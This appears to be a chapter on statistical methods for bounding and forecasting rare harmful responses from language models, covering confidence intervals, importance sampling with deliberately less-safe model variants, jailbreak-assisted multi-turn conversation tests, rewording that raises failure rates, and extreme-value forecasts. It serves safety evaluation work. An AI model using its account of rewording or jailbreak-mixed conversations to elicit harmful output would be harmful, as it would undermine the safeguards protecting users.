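The bootstrap is one way to estimate uncertainty without a formula. The tester redraws 1,000 responses with replacement from the observed 1,000 and recomputes the summary. After repeating this thousands of times, the tester takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. SHARP reports bootstrap intervals. For model B's CVaR at 0.95, the bootstrap gives 0.24 to 0.58, close to the 0.23 to 0.57 from the formula.

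The bootstrap fails for the maximum. A redrawn test contains only scores from the original test, so its maximum can't exceed the observed one, although a new test's maximum could. If a single response has the highest score, about 63% of redrawn tests will include it and have the same maximum, however many prompts the tester uses.

The bootstrap understates the uncertainty in model A's maximum and CVaR because it cannot redraw severe failures that were absent from the original test. Practically every redrawn test for model A has a maximum of 0.2. But the data are also compatible with a 0.3% rate of complete failure, and at that rate 95% of new tests would have a maximum of 1.

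### Intervals that assume no shape

Some intervals are valid for any distribution of scores, as long as the responses are independent draws. For quantiles, the tester can find these intervals just by counting ranks. In 1,000 responses, the number beyond the true VaR at 0.95 varies between about 37 and 64, so the interval runs from the 936th score to the 964th. Both scores are 0 for model B and 0.2 for models A and C. For model B's VaR at 0.98, the interval runs from the 971st score, which is 0, to the 989th, which is 1, so it covers the whole scale. The interval for model C's VaR at 0.99 runs from 0.2 to 1.

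For the mean, Hoeffding's inequality uses only the fact that scores lie between 0 and 1. It gives an upper 95% limit of

sample mean + √(ln(1/0.05) / (2n))

With 1,000 prompts the second term is 0.039, so all three models get an upper limit of 0.059. This is about twice the limit of 0.027 that the normal approximation gives for model B, because it holds for any shape of the harm distribution.

CVaR is harder to estimate, because a few unseen severe responses can change it a lot. *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk* (Thomas and Learned-Miller, 2019) proves a lower bound that is always tighter than Brown's from 2007, and an upper bound that was significantly tighter than Brown's in most of the paper's tests but can be looser. *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk Errata* (Thomas, 2020) corrects a formula that integrated over the wrong tail, which matters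 to anyone implementing the method.

*Quantile Risk Control* (Snell, Zollo and colleagues, 2022) gives upper limits for the mean, quantiles and CVaR together. It first calculates a lower limit for F(x), the share of responses that score *x* or less, that holds at every *x* at once. This gives an upper limit for every quantile, and averaging those upper limits over the tail gives one for CVaR.

The simplest version subtracts the same amount from F everywhere. For 1,000 prompts and 95% confidence, that amount is again 0.039, which is like turning 39 harmless responses into complete failures. The resulting upper limits on CVaR are correct but almost useless. Model A's worst 50 responses would consist of 39 scores of 1 and 11 scores of 0.2, for a CVaR of 0.82. Model C would get 0.90 and model B would get 1.

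A constant allowance is larger than necessary near the ends of F, because F varies much less from sample to sample there than in the middle. A tester who looked only at the highest score would need an allowance of 0.003, one-thirteenth of the constant one. Snell and colleagues therefore use the Berk–Jones method, which adjusts the allowance to each rank. They also add a version that ignores the lower ranks to get tighter limits in the tail.

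They tested these limits in 1,000 random trials on MS-COCO, a collection of photographs in which a vision model has to identify objects. The constant allowance gave an upper limit of 1 for CVaR. Berk–Jones lowered it to 0.453 and the tail version to 0.419, but the CVaR on new photographs was 0.207, so even the best limit was about twice the observed value. For the mean, the best limit was 0.055 and the observed value was 0.048. *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* (2026) also describes the limits from Snell and colleagues' approach as conservative.

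Because the limits hold for every quantile at once, they remain valid even if a tester chooses the summary after seeing the scores. Narrower intervals usually lack this advantage.

Zollo and colleagues used the method to choose a chatbot's standing instructions. They wrote 20 candidates, collected 3,500 user queries, and had a classifier score the toxicity of each response from Flan-T5-XXL, an early open model. They required 95% confidence that VaR at 0.925 would not exceed 0.05. On new queries, the candidate with the highest average helpfulness exceeded this limit, while the most helpful candidate among those that passed the check stayed within it.

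Two sets of instructions that looked almost interchangeable gave very different responses at the 0.925 quantile. The instructions to share wisdom and be friendly gave a suggestion to bomb a roller coaster, while those to share knowledge and be kind gave a definition of a honky-tonk. The requirement does not limit the other 7.5% of responses, and it holds only if future queries resemble the 3,500.

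Zollo and colleagues tried to relax that last condition. They had 40,000 scored responses to ordinary queries and 38,961 red-team queries without scores, and they resampled the ordinary queries to resemble the red-team ones. They wanted an upper limit on median toxicity for the red-team queries, where the observed median was 0.00083. The uncorrected limit, 0.00078, was slightly too low. The corrected limit, 0.0154, was high enough but about 19 times the observed median.

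### What a clean result shows

Model A had no complete failures in 1,000 prompts. If its true rate of complete failure is *p*, the chance of that result is (1 − *p*)^1,000. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.003, so 0.3% is an upper 95% confidence limit. More generally, the rule of three states that with no failures in *n* prompts, the upper limit is close to 3/*n*, because ln(1/0.05) is almost exactly 3.

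If model A's failure rate were at that upper limit, its CVaR would be 0.25 at the 0.95 level and 0.44 at the 0.99 level, instead of the 0.20 ± 0 from the standard formula. One complete failure on the next prompt would raise the upper limit for the failure rate from 0.30% to 0.47%. The lower limit after a clean test is always 0, which *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) calls trivial because it is true of every model.

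Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how far a clean result should change someone's mind. The paper is a single-author preprint from the research arm of APIsec, a security company, and Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary. Suppose a developer claims to have halved a failure rate, from 0.1% to 0.05%. The likelihood ratio compares how probable a clean test is at the two rates:

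likelihood ratio = [(1 − 0.001) / (1 − 0.0005)]ⁿ

For the 520 prompts of AdvBench, an older public benchmark, this ratio is 0.77, where 1 would mean no evidence. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the test would now give the higher one a 44% chance. If the claim were a reduction from 1% to 0.5%, the same clean test would give a ratio of 0.07, which is strong evidence.

Kaur derives the required ratio from how much worse a mistaken release is than an unnecessary delay. A regulator who considers a mistaken release 100 times worse, and starts from even odds, needs a ratio of 0.01 or lower. That takes 915 clean prompts if the rates are 1% and 0.5%, and 9,204 if they are 0.1% and 0.05%.

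A simpler requirement is that a model with an unacceptable failure rate should have less than a 5% chance of showing no failures. This takes 299 prompts if the rate is 1% (0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05) and 2,995 if it is 0.1%. A test of 299 prompts is also the smallest in which the highest score is an upper 95% confidence limit for VaR at 0.99.

Kaur applies these calculations to eight public test suites with between 250 and 2,100 prompts. Seven have at least 299 prompts, so a clean result on any of them would be good evidence against a failure rate of 1%. None has the 2,995 prompts needed for equally good evidence against a rate of 0.1%. A model with that failure rate would get a clean result 59% of the time on AdvBench and 73% of the time on StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts.

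Comparing two models' harm rates takes more prompts than setting an upper limit on one model's rate. A tester needs about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5%. With the eight suites, the chance of detecting that drop ranges from 15% to 59%.

Kaur's audit compares only the sizes of the eight suites, because it assumes the same failure rates for all of them. The smallest suite, XSTest, contributes 250 prompts that test whether models refuse too much, and the largest, SafetyBench, consists of multiple-choice questions. Despite these limitations, the broad result still holds, because no suite of a few hundred prompts can distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 from zero.

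Kaur claims that a clean result can be stronger evidence than an observed failure. With 520 prompts and rates of 1% and 0.5%, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure, but both results favour the lower rate. The expected number of failures is about five at the higher rate and between two and three at the lower, so a single failure is fewer than expected at either rate. At rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, a single failure favours the higher rate and is stronger evidence than a clean result.

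A better attack can provide more evidence than a longer list of prompts. Kaur imagines a red-team campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails against a particular model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. Getting about the same reduction from a list would take 4,400 prompts with no harmful responses, if unsafe models had a harm rate of 0.1% and safe ones 0.05%. If the campaign instead succeeded against 85% of safe models, its failure would reduce the odds by only a third. An attack's success rate is therefore uninformative without its success rate against models known to be safe, which is difficult to measure. The campaign also counts as one trial, even if it involves a hundred prompts, because the attacker adapts each prompt to the last response.

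Kaur calculates that for failures rarer than about 1 in 70,000, even 100,000 prompts without a failure would not halve the odds of the higher rate. Estimating rates this low requires extrapolating beyond the test.

### Prompts that resemble each other

All these intervals assume that the responses are independent. Real benchmarks often contain families of prompts built from one template, and a model that fails on one member of a family is more likely to fail on the others. The usual correction is the design effect:

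design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here *m* is the average family size and ρ is the correlation between scores within a family. The effective sample size is the number of prompts divided by the design effect. If model B's 1,000 prompts formed 40 families of 25 with a correlation of 0.1, the design effect would be 3.4, and the prompts would carry as much information as 294 independent ones. The margins would grow by a factor of √3.4, from 0.009 to 0.016 for the mean and from 0.17 to 0.32 for CVaR at 0.95. Kaur advises against using the effective sample size in the Clopper–Pearson formula, because the formula is valid only for a count of independent trials. Kaur instead recommends a model that represents the families directly.

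Repeated responses to one prompt also form a family. With 10 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, the model that always fails on the same 20 prompts has a correlation of 1 between responses to the same prompt. The design effect is therefore 10, and the 10,000 responses are equivalent to only 1,000 independent ones, so the mean stays at 0.02 ± 0.009. For the model that fails 2% of the time on every prompt, the correlation is 0, so all 10,000 responses count as independent and the margin drops to 0.003.

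Worst-of-*k* is an average of one number per prompt, so it has an ordinary standard error. With *k* = 10, worst-of-*k* is 0.02 ± 0.009 for the first model and 0.18 ± 0.02 for the second.

Kaur uses Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 as an example of what goes wrong in practice. Anthropic tested 328 prompts with five responses each and reported that on four prompts the model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Four out of 328 gives an interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of such prompts. But users receive individual responses, and the card doesn't give enough information to calculate what share of the 1,640 responses were harmful. On one of the four prompts, the attack worked about half the time.

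### Bounds for whole conversations

The turns of a conversation depend on one another even more than similar prompts do, because the model reads all the earlier turns when it responds. *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) therefore treats the whole conversation as one trial.

They took 68 harmful goals in chemistry, biology and cybercrime from HarmBench and had language models write 100 less obviously harmful questions related to each. They linked questions with similar meanings, and a program then assembled conversations at random, for example by following the links toward a question close to the harmful goal. A conversation counted as a failure if GPT-4o judged that any response revealed the goal. For each goal and each way of assembling conversations, they sampled 50 conversations and calculated a Clopper–Pearson interval for the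 probability of failure.

For DeepSeek-R1 on cybercrime, when the program mixed random questions with occasional jailbreaks, the median interval was 72% to 94%. Fifty conversations are plenty to show that a model is unsafe but far too few to show that it is safe, since 50 clean conversations give an interval from 0% to 7.1%, and a single failure raises the upper limit to 10.6%. The best results in the study, from Claude Sonnet 4 and Amazon's Nova Premier, are intervals of this kind. About 1 in 20 intervals should miss the true rate, or about two of the 40 cybercrime goals for each model and method.

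Each interval also applies only to conversations assembled the same way, so it doesn't estimate how often real conversations produce harmful responses. For Claude Sonnet 4 on cybercrime, the median interval was 3% to 21% with random questions and jailbreaks, and 20% to 47% when the program steered the conversation toward the harmful goal.

Wang and colleagues also sent each question on its own, and this test alone would have missed much of the risk. For DeepSeek-R1 on cybercrime, the lower limit for conversations was more than five percentage points above the single-question failure rate in 157 of 160 cases. The lower limit exceeded the failure rate for fixed five-question conversations by that much in only 22 cases.

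Another approach is to find a lower bound on the probability that each turn is safe, then multiply these bounds across the conversation. If every turn has at least a 99% chance of being safe, whatever came before it, a 20-turn conversation has at least a 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, chance of being safe. This lower bound falls quickly as conversations get longer. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) tightens it by grouping similar turns and tracking how the model's safety margin changes during the conversation.

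### Uncertainty about the judge

None of these intervals accounts for a judge's mistakes. The interval for DeepSeek-R1 describes how often GPT-4o would label its conversations harmful. Testing more conversations would narrow the interval but would not make GPT-4o more accurate.

A tester can bound the judge's error rates in the same way as a model's failure rate, by comparing the judge's verdicts with human labels. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) does this for judges that decide whether to let a request through. It counts the labelled attacks the judge missed and calculates a Clopper–Pearson upper limit, with a stricter confidence level when it compares several versions of the judge's instructions. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) extends the method to judges that abstain when they are too uncertain. The limit then applies to the verdicts they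 give, provided the thresholds for abstaining are fixed in advance.

The number of human labels matters a lot when severe failures are rare. If the judge scores none of 300 responses that people labelled harmless as a complete failure, its false alarm rate could still be as high as 1% by the rule of three. That rate would produce about ten false alarms in a test of 1,000 prompts, which is half the number of model B's complete failures and twice the number of model C's. For model C, bringing the expected number down to one would take about 3,000 labelled harmless responses without a false alarm.

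## Estimating failures too rare for the test set to show

Suppose model A, which had no complete failures in 1,000 prompts, fails completely once in every 100,000 responses on average. A 1,000-prompt test has a 1% chance of showing such a failure, but a million requests would produce about ten. None of the five summaries can reveal this risk, because each uses only the scores from the test. A tester can instead measure the chance of failure on each prompt, even when it is tiny, and extrapolate from the riskiest prompts in the test to riskier ones the test left out.

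### A probability for each prompt

The failure probability pᵢ of prompt *i* is a graded score even when the judge returns only pass-or-fail verdicts. The model may refuse two prompts in the test but fail on one of them once in 20 attempts and on the other once in a million.

These probabilities also show how risk builds up with use. If *n* requests arrive and the model answers each one once, the chance of at least one harmful response is

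1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

If three prompts have failure probabilities of 0.1, 0.001 and 0.00001, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.9 × 0.999 × 0.99999, or 10.1%, and nearly all of it comes from the first prompt. But a million requests, each with a one-in-a-million probability of failure, give a 63% chance of at least one failure, even though no single prompt is likely to cause one.

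### Ten thousand responses to each request

Angell and colleagues measured these probabilities by brute force. They sent the 313 requests of StrongREJECT, without any jailbreak, to five fairly small open-weight models. They drew one response per request at temperature 0, then 10,000 per request at temperature 1.0, or about three million responses per model. The share of requests with at least one harmful response was:

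| | One response | 10,000 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, that is a rise from 5 requests to about 230, and for Olmo-3-7B, from 1 to 56. Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more once each request had about 1,000 responses. Presumably Qwen has more requests on which it fails fairly often, and Llama has more on which it fails very rarely.

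The right-hand column is a worst-of-*k* summary with *k* at 10,000, so it is extremely sensitive to the judge's errors. If the judge wrongly flagged one in 7,400 of Llama-3.1-8B's refusals, spread evenly over the requests, these false alarms alone would produce the 74.0%.

The same judge can't have made errors that often on Olmo's responses, or Olmo's figure would be far above 17.9%. A uniform false alarm rate of about one in 50,000 would account for all of that 17.9%. But models word their refusals differently, and the judge may misread one style more often than another, so some of the 74.0% may be judge error, although probably not most of it.

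### Importance sampling

Three million responses per model is too many for routine testing, and nearly all of them are refusals that add little information. Importance sampling, an old technique for estimating rare events, draws the responses from a less safe variant of the model instead. The variant produces harmful responses more often, and the tester corrects for that by weighting each one:

estimated pᵢ = (1/k) × Σ [P(x) / Q(x)] × h(x)

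The sum runs over the *k* sampled responses. P(x) is the probability that the original model gives exactly the response *x*, and Q(x) is the probability that the variant does. The verdict h(x) is 1 if *x* is harmful and 0 if not.

Suppose a model has only three possible responses to some request: a refusal and two harmful responses, X and Y. The tester draws 500 responses from the variant and gets each one as often as expected:

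| | Probability in the original | Probability in the variant | Weight | Number in 500 | Number × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.9999 | 0.80 | not needed | 400 | 0 |
| Response X | 0.00009 | 0.15 | 0.0006 | 75 | 0.045 |
| Response Y | 0.00001 | 0.05 | 0.0002 | 25 | 0.005 |

The contributions add up to 0.05. Dividing by 500 gives 0.0001, which is the original model's true chance of a harmful response. If the tester had drawn 500 responses from the original model, they would have had a 95% chance of seeing no failures. A single failure would have given an estimate of 0.002, which is 20 times too high.

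How precise the weighted estimate is depends on two properties of the variant. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, write the variance as

variance = (p² / k) × [(1 − r) / r + D / r]

*r* is the share of the variant's responses that are harmful. D measures how unevenly the variant boosts the harmful responses, and is 0 if the variant multiplies all their probabilities by the same factor. In the example, *r* is 0.2 and D is 0.12, so the brackets contain 4 + 0.6 = 4.6 and the standard error is √(4.6 / 500), or about 10% of the estimate. Direct sampling would need more than a million responses to be as precise.

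In practice, the reduction in samples is much smaller. A real response is hundreds of words long, and its weight is the product of one ratio per word or piece of a word, so small differences between the two models multiply into large ones. Angell and colleagues report that their estimates match brute-force ones with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, typically 500 to 1,000 responses per request instead of 10,000. They chose one variant of each model using a tenth of the requests, then used it for every request. They also tested two milder failings, flattery and invented facts, on 20 prompts each. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for flattery, the rarer failing.

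The brute-force estimates are also uncertain. Ten harmful responses in 10,000 give an estimate of 0.1%, with a 95% interval from 0.05% to 0.18%. The comparison on the harmful requests leaves out every request that drew no harmful response in 10,000 attempts, which excludes 82% of the requests for Olmo-3-7B. The lowest probability in the check is therefore one in 10,000, as Yang and colleagues point out. Angell and colleagues publish some far smaller estimates, including 5 in a trillion for Phi-4. These could be right, but they are too small for anyone to check by direct sampling.

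### Failures that the variant misses

The weighted estimate is unbiased, meaning it is correct on average over many repeated tests. A single test can still give a badly wrong estimate with no sign of the error. Suppose the variant in the example gives response Y a probability of 0.2 but barely raises the probability of response X, to 0.0001. The weights are now 0.9 for X and 0.00005 for Y.

In 95% of tests with 500 responses, X never appears. The tester sees about 100 copies of Y and estimates the failure probability at 0.00001, ten times too low. In the other 5%, X appears at least once and the estimate is at least 18 times too high. The average estimate over all tests still equals the true probability, 0.0001.

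A wide spread in the weights is the usual warning sign, but here the tester sees 100 harmful responses with identical weights and would conclude that the estimate is precise. D has risen from 0.12 to about 1,600, but the tester can't detect this from a sample with no X in it. Yang and colleagues also say of their own method that stable-looking weights don't prove that the variant covers every way of failing.

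Yang and colleagues tested their method on events for which they could calculate the correct probability. In a typical event, a particular word appears somewhere in a short text. The model computes a probability for every possible next word at each step, so adding up the chances that the word first appears at each step gives an accurate reference value, even if the word never comes up. They checked over 300 such events, some with probabilities as low as one in a billion, on GPT-2 and a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2.

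For single words with probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, the reported saving in computation averages over 800-fold, including the computation used to prepare the variant. On GPT-2, with 128 responses per estimate, 95% of estimates for the rarest words were within a factor of about 16 of the true value. That is accurate enough to tell whether a failure happens once in a million responses or once in a billion, but not to compare two similar models. Harm is harder to estimate than the probability of a single word, because a harmful response can take many forms and no calculation gives its true probability in advance.

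### A rival method and an independent test

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, generate many responses in parallel from the original model rather than the variant. They pause at intervals to sort the unfinished responses into groups. They then copy responses in groups that have few and drop some from crowded groups, adjusting the weights so that each group's total weight stays the same.

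Suppose 10 of 1,000 unfinished responses look unusual, with a combined weight of 0.01. The method might replace them with 500 copies that each have a weight of 0.01 / 500 = 0.00002, and cut the other 990 to 500. If 25 of the copies end in a harmful response and none of the others do, the estimate is 25 × 0.00002 = 0.0005. The estimate is unbiased however the responses are grouped, but bad grouping makes it noisier instead of more precise.

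Liu and colleagues compared their method with that of Angell and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B, using five runs of 1,024 responses each. The table gives the error of the average estimate relative to a reference value from 10,000 direct samples. The last column gives the calculated standard error that five runs of plain direct sampling would have had, including the noise in the reference value.

| | Reference probability | Importance sampling | Weighted ensemble | Direct sampling (calculated) |
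|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 31% | 14% | 11% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 44% | 16% | 9% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 129% | 26% | 34% |

The new method did better than importance sampling in all three categories, but plain sampling would probably have done about as well as the new method. Failures with a 3% probability are not rare enough to justify either technique.

The importance sampling in this test also seems to have been poorly set up. Its variant should produce harmful responses far more often than the original model, but only 2.3% of its responses on disinformation were harmful, slightly below the original's 2.6%. On hate, the variant produced about half as many harmful responses as the original. The test shows that the method can fail when someone else applies it, but not how well it works with a suitable variant.

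Liu and colleagues also tested their method on a rarer event, toxic stories from a very small model, with a reference probability of about 1.2 in 100,000. The best version of the method was about twice as efficient as direct sampling. The reference probability is based on about 13 toxic stories out of roughly a million, so its margin of error is more than 50%. The published errors, 1% for one version of the method and 35% for importance sampling, are both within that margin.

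Their more convincing result came from changing the definition of harm. They reused samples drawn for one toxicity threshold at a lower one, which made the event about seven times as common. The importance-sampling estimate went from within 3% of the reference to 58% too low, while most versions of the new method stayed within about 2%. A variant chosen to produce one kind of harm may rarely produce the kinds that a later definition adds, so a tester who changes the judge or the threshold has to draw new samples.

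### The effect of rewording

A precise estimate for one prompt may be a poor guide to how often a model fails on the same request in different words. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 rewrite 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to get past safeguards, and estimated the failure probability for every version. Rewording often changed the probability by several orders of magnitude. In one case, Phi-4's estimated failure probability rose from about one in a million for the original to 19% for the riskiest rewrite.

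The highest of 25 noisy estimates will tend to be too high, so the team checked by directly sampling 100 new responses to the original and riskiest rewrite of each of 100 requests. These samples confirmed the effect. The share of requests with at least one harmful response rose from 11% with the originals to 61% with the rewrites for Llama-3.1-8B, from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 5% to 31% for Phi-4.

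Because the wording matters so much, a developer needs to know how failure probabilities vary over all the prompts that users might send. Let F(τ) be the share of prompts whose failure probability is at most τ. If *n* new prompts are independent draws from the same population, the chance that at least one of them has a failure probability above τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ

For instance, if 1% of test prompts fail more than a tenth of the time, the chance that 100 new prompts include at least one of this kind is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Angell and colleagues split their 7,725 rewrites at random, used 30% to estimate F, and found that the formula predicted the remaining 70% well.

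This was a fairly easy test. Each request had 25 rewrites, so nearly every request had versions on both sides of the split, and the new prompts were new only in wording. The formula also can't extrapolate beyond the riskiest prompt in the test. For any τ above that prompt's probability, F(τ) is 1, so the predicted risk is 0 however many requests users send.

### Extrapolating to riskier prompts

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes estimating a small probability directly from forecasting it. The best-known forecasting method comes from *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), by Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic. The method uses a test set of, say, 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest failure probability among 90,000.

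They first convert each probability to a score:

score = −log(−log p)

The score rises with *p*, and it spreads out very small probabilities that would otherwise all sit next to 0. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, shows that the upper tails of many distributions come to resemble one of three standard shapes. For one of them, named after the mathematician Emil Gumbel, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls along a straight line as the score rises:

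log(share of prompts above the score) = a × score + b

Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. Suppose 1 in 100 test prompts has a failure probability above 10⁻⁶ and 1 in 1,000 has one above 10⁻⁴. The score rises by 0.41 between these two points, so it should rise by another 0.41 for each further factor of ten:

| Share of prompts | Score | Failure probability above |
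|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2.63 | 0.000001 |
| 1 in 1,000 | −2.22 | 0.0001 |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | −1.81 | 0.002 |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | −1.41 | 0.017 |

A test in which the riskiest prompt failed once in 10,000 attempts predicts that a deployment with 100,000 prompts will include one that fails about once in 60 attempts.

The forecast depends heavily on the few riskiest prompts. If the second probability in the table were 10⁻³ instead of 10⁻⁴, the last forecast would be 0.18, and if it were 10⁻⁵, the forecast would be 0.0003. Fitting the line to ten prompts instead of two reduces this sensitivity but doesn't remove it, and the published forecasts don't include margins of error.

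### How accurate were the forecasts?

For their main test, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 prompts on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They fitted the line using 100 to 1,000 prompts and forecast the highest failure probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested four models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both before safety training. For comparison, they also fitted a bell curve to all the scores, not just the highest ten, and calculated the expected maximum from the curve. They call this the log-normal method.

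| | Line through the ten highest scores | Log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in orders of magnitude | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Forecasts below the true value | 34% | 72% |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. But 72% of the forecasts from the line were within one order of magnitude. Even if all of those missed by a full factor of ten, the other 28% would have to miss by more than three orders of magnitude on average. A developer who uses the method will usually get a reasonable answer but sometimes a wildly wrong one, and will have no way to tell which they got.

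Using 1,000 test prompts instead of 100 reduced the average error by about 0.7 orders of magnitude, but the log-normal method barely improved. Jones and colleagues write that forecasts get gradually worse as the deployment grows, but their errors for 90,000 prompts are among the lowest they report. Those errors come from a single split of the prompts for each topic and model, so they may be low by chance.

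Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates. If the forecast is too high, the developer spends time on unnecessary tests or safeguards. If the forecast is one in a million and the true value is one in a hundred, the developer may release the model, and a user who finds the riskiest prompt will need about a hundred attempts to get a harmful response. The log-normal method tends to underestimate because the many low-risk prompts determine its curve, which then falls too steeply at the top. The line's low rate of underestimates is not enough on its own, since a forecast of 1 for every model would never be too low, but its average error was also smaller.

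The gap between the two methods is wider when forecasting how many prompts are risky. Jones and colleagues predicted what share of prompts would exceed a set failure probability when almost none of the test prompts did. The line's forecasts were off by about 0.8 orders of magnitude, and the log-normal method's by 3.3 to 4.0. They also forecast the chance of at least one failure in up to 500,000 requests (the product formula at the start of this section), which could be high even when no single prompt failed often. The average errors were 1.3 for the line and 2.5 for the log-normal method.

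### What the forecasts take for granted

In most of these tests, Jones and colleagues chose one fixed sentence containing dangerous information for each topic and calculated the probability that the model would produce it word for word. This takes a single computation per prompt instead of thousands of samples, but it misses any harmful response that gives the same information in different words.

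A smaller check on Claude 3.5 Haiku used 10,000 prompts with at least 100 sampled responses each, and counted a response as harmful if it contained a keyword. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, against 0.47 for a tester who assumed that the highest probability in the test would stay the highest. The error was low partly because, with 100 responses per prompt, the lowest measurable probability above 0 is 1%, which leaves much less room for error than when probabilities go down to one in a billion. Many of the plots in this check were also close to straight lines, but not all.

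Angell and colleagues suggest using importance sampling to estimate the probabilities for such forecasts. This would replace the fixed sentence with a judge's verdict, so the judge's errors would enter the extrapolation. If the judge always labels a certain harmless response as harmful, a prompt that tends to produce that response will have one of the highest scores and help set the slope of the line. A judge that misses a whole kind of harm will make the forecast too low.

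The forecasts also assume that test prompts and real prompts come from the same population. Suppose 1% of real requests use a technique that the test didn't cover, and the model fails on 1% of those. Then 100,000 requests would include 1,000 that use the technique, and about ten of those would get harmful responses, whatever the forecast was. Jones and colleagues didn't test such shifts, and they note that attackers may adapt to the model. Developers can make test prompts more like real ones by drawing them from recent use, although this works better for ordinary users than for attackers.

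Even when test and deployment prompts come from the same population, the test sample has to be large enough to show how the tail behaves. If one prompt in 50,000 contains a phrase that makes the model comply every time, a test of 1,000 prompts has a 2% chance of including such a prompt, and a deployment with 90,000 has an 83% chance. If the test includes none, its ten highest scores don't reflect the phrase's effect, and the forecast would be wrong even if those scores fell on a perfectly straight line.

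Access to the model limits who can use these methods. Importance sampling, as Angell and colleagues practise it, requires the model's weights, which outside testers of commercial models rarely have. The weighted ensemble method can work without the model's internal data, though less precisely, if the tester can pause and resume responses. The forecasting method can work from sampled responses alone, but then needs a great many of them.

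Sampling a less safe variant of an AI agent can also cause harm during the test itself. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) applies the forecasting method to agents and trains them so that forecasts of their worst cases become more accurate. It points out that importance sampling deliberately causes many failures during the test. A tester can keep harmful text in a private file, but an agent that deletes data or attacks a system may do real damage unless the tester has isolated it completely.

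## Whether the choice of summary changes which model looks safer

Models A, B and C have the same mean by design, so a tail summary can easily separate them. Real models rarely have the same mean, and we need data to find out whether a tail summary ranks them differently than the mean does. The most detailed data come from SHARP. Abhishek and colleagues tested 11 models on the same 901 socially sensitive prompts and reported both the mean and CVaR at 0.95. Their figures give little support to their conclusion that averages hide tail risk.

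### How SHARP scores a response

The three judges (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) rate each response for bias, unfair treatment of groups, ethical problems and unreliable information. After combining the judges' ratings, SHARP has four scores between 0 and 1, and it merges them as if each were a separate chance of failure:

h = 1 − (1 − bias) × (1 − fairness) × (1 − ethics) × (1 − unreliability)

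A response that scores 0.5 for bias, 0.2 for fairness and 0 for the other two gets 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6. Four scores of 0.5 give 0.94. A last step stretches the top of the scale:

log-risk = −log(1 − h + 10⁻⁶)

The log-risk is 0.9 when *h* is 0.6, 2.8 when *h* is 0.94, 4.6 when *h* is 0.99 and 13.8 when *h* is 1. The small constant keeps the logarithm finite when *h* is 1. Abhishek and colleagues average the log-risk over all 901 prompts for the mean, and over the worst 46 for CVaR.

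### Two nearly identical rankings

The table lists the models from the lowest mean to the highest, with 95% bootstrap intervals in brackets:

| | Mean log-risk | CVaR at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.16 (0.13–0.19) | 1.69 (1.31–2.00) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.45 (0.39–0.52) | 3.78 (3.30–4.25) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.46 (0.40–0.52) | 3.50 (3.15–3.83) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.56 (0.49–0.63) | 3.87 (3.48–4.27) |
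| Qwen3-235B | 0.59 (0.51–0.67) | 3.90 (3.34–4.67) |
| GPT-4o | 0.75 (0.67–0.83) | 4.52 (4.07–4.94) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.21 (1.11–1.31) | 5.29 (4.95–5.61) |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 1.30 (1.19–1.41) | 5.73 (5.11–6.49) |
| Mistral Large | 1.32 (1.20–1.45) | 5.99 (5.28–6.88) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.97 (1.82–2.12) | 7.93 (6.65–9.33) |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.15 (2.00–2.31) | 8.40 (6.89–10.17) |

Among the 11 models, the mean and CVaR give the same order for 54 of the 55 pairs. The exception is Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Claude's mean is 3% lower, but Gemini's CVaR is 7% lower, and their intervals overlap on both measures.

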